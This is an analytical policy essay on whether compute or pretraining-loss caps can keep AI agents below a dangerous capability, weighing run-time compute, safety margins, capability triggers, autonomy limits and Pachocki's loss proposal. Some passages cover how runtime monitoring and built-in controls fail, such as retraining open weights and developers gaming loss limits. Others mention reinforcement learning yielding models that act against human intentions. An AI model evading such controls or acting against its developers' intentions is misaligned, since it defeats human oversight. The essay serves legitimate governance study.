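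The rate is hard to measure. Individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once scores are near the top or bottom, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many benchmarks to study long-run trends, including algorithmic progress. Erben and colleagues note that directly testing the efficiency of algorithms at the scale of leading models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The rate may also vary by skill. K2's developers concentrated on coding and tool use, so the compute needed for those skills could have fallen much faster than the average.

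Even a well-measured past rate can be a poor guide to the future. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text they have not seen. Pretraining loss, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate, but takes about eight months at the new one. More compute and better methods both lower the loss, so these figures do not isolate algorithmic progress. Still, a regulator who extrapolated from the four years of steady data would soon have underestimated the rate by a factor of seven.

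### Compute used at run time

A model can also become more capable without any further training, by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could undermine governance through training compute thresholds. He cites research suggesting that ten times as much compute at run time often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining compute. His rule of thumb can be written as:

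Equivalent training compute = C × m^0.7

Here m is the multiple by which the user increases run-time compute. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute. The formula gives 6 × 10^26, which he rounds to the level of a 10^27 model. By the same formula, K2 would need about 150 times its normal run-time compute to perform like a 10^26 model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need about five times its normal amount.

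These multiples are rough. Changing the exponent from 0.7 to either end of the range Ord cites moves the figure for K2 to as low as 33 or as high as 1,100. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more run-time compute usually replaces about 100 times the training compute, which is somewhat less run-time compute than Ord's estimate requires.

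Extra run-time compute helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Ord also points out that many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of compute, and that users pay the extra cost for every task. This makes the method unattractive for everyday work, but someone who needs X only a few times might accept the cost.

Ord suggests a two-tier rule as a possible fix. It would cover all models above 10^26 operations of pretraining, as well as models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to exploit large amounts of run-time compute. The rule would clearly cover DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which learned to reason at length. It would not cover gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons but used only about 3 × 10^23 operations. K2 is a difficult case because its first version had no extended reasoning, but Moonshot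 trained it to work through long tasks with tools, which also uses more compute at run time. Ord acknowledges that his rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

The rule would have another weakness as a cap. A developer could legally pretrain a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and release the weights without reasoning training, which someone else could then add. The reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero took at most 8 × 10^22 operations, or about $55,000 at Clark's prices, so inspectors would have to find very small training runs to enforce the second tier.

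### How wide a safety margin would have to be

A regulator could accept that the forecast will be wrong and set the cap well below it. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements in post-training. That would lower a 10^26 cap to 10^25, and K2 and GLM-4.5 would still have been well under it.

A margin that covered all the known sources of error would be much wider. Suppose a forecaster in October 2023 concluded that X would take 10^26 operations with current methods, and wanted a cap that would hold for two years. Threefold algorithmic progress each year would divide that figure by nine. Post-training would divide it by another 5 to 20, according to the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. If users could increase run-time compute a hundredfold, it would be divided by another 25 under Ord's rule. The total margin would be a factor of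 about 1,100 to 4,500, which puts the cap at 2 to 9 × 10^22 operations.

That is below the training compute of every agent in the record. It would ban training runs that cost between about $15,000 and $60,000. The calculation exaggerates somewhat, because measures of algorithmic progress already include some gains from post-training. But even MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 leaves a margin of only a factor of 100 below 10^26. A cap with a wide enough margin to be reliable would prohibit much ordinary research, and the regulator would still have to trust the original forecast.

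### Capability tests, autonomy and company size

A capability trigger applies when a model passes a test, whatever its training compute. It would have avoided some of the worst mistakes of a compute cap. For example, a trigger at 60% on SWE-bench Verified would have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, K2 and even gpt-oss-20b, but not GPT-4.5 or Llama 3.1 405B. A test of biological knowledge would have covered different models, so the regulator would have to decide which abilities matter.

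A developer can test partly trained versions and stop if one crosses the trigger, but by then a model with something close to X already exists. Testing is also becoming less dependable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research as increasingly hard to measure. A cap can be enforced without testing for X, but the forecast behind it still depends on such tests, because nobody can estimate how much compute X requires without a way to recognise X.

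*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how long an agent can act without human involvement. In the simplest version, an agent may take T steps in a row only if experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 steps carry very little risk. A step limit targets agents more directly than a count of training operations, and it avoids having to define a single "run" when agents store and share results. But steps are an unreliable measure of ability. GPT-5 needed 45% fewer tool calls than o3 and solved more problems, so a step limit could restrict the weaker agent more.

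A limit on autonomy also has to be enforced while people are using the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models at run time and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself. Controls built into a model also fail if someone retrains it, which anyone can do if the weights are open.

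Rules based on a developer's size don't require a compute forecast. They could cover a company's total spending on research, including the experiments that a limit on individual models leaves out. Size is a sensible way to decide who can afford to write reports and hire auditors. It is a worse basis for a ban, because if only large companies had to stay below a given level, a smaller one could legally train a model above it, and a training run the size of K2's costs only about $2 million at Clark's prices.

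### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed replacing compute with a measure of how much a model has learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which is equivalent to pretraining loss. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47% by the same conversion, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

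Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Monitoring now relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and one possible milestone is a successor to that method.

A loss limit removes one of the assumptions behind a compute cap, because the regulator does not need to forecast how fast pretraining methods will improve. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit still applies at the same loss. The developer can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit.

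Kaplan's main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is to the remaining assumption, which concerns post-training. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it does not affect pretraining loss. The table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
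|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. A cap of 10^26 operations would probably have done the same, so switching from compute to loss would have fixed little for the agents of 2025.

Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 upgrade and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. This fits the earlier inference that Anthropic made the October upgrade through post-training, although two separate pretraining runs could also have reached similar losses. Loss also does not reflect run-time compute. Pachocki himself notes that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

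Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by changing training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never predicts the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from legitimate training choices.

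Even honest measurements are hard to compare. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character would remove much of that difference. Developers would also need a shared set of test texts, since each currently uses its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could create one fairly easily.

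Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train, then use all those improvements at once when the limit rose.

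Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still support a loss limit. They think it would gain time and that developers could later add rules on algorithms and post-training. But they also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a loss limit set today might not prevent the capability that worries them most.

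### Whether the defence of thresholds extends to caps

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, which only has to separate a small group of models worth examining from a much larger group that is very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. This defence does not depend on predicting when models become dangerous. If evaluations show that early precautions were unnecessary, a regulator can drop them.

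Regulators can also adjust the compute threshold as the field advances. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability, so they advised the European Union to raise its threshold to 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

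This defence mostly fails for a cap, because a cap has no second stage in which an evaluation could clear a harmless model. A moving threshold does not help either, because once every developer obeys a cap set at a tenth of the largest run to date, nobody does a larger run and the cap stays where it is.

A cap also limits what a regulator can learn. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if the models above it turned out to pose little risk, but under a cap there are no new models above it to study. The regulator could still learn that the cap is too high from dangerous models trained below it, but evidence that it is too low would have to come from models trained before the cap, exempt projects or another forecast.

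Heim and Koessler allow compute to determine safeguards directly when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few wealthy companies. A cap at 10^27 might qualify, but it would probably not have stopped any of the agents of 2024 and 2025. MIRI's low cap doesn't require a forecast of what compute will make possible, but the case for it depends on the risk of a catastrophe, not on evidence that a given capability needs a particular amount of compute.

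Pachocki's proposal gives a cap something like a second stage, because each limit would lift when monitoring reached an agreed milestone. Developers would then have less need to predict the next capability and could concentrate on whether they were ready for it, but they would still have to choose the first limit. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.
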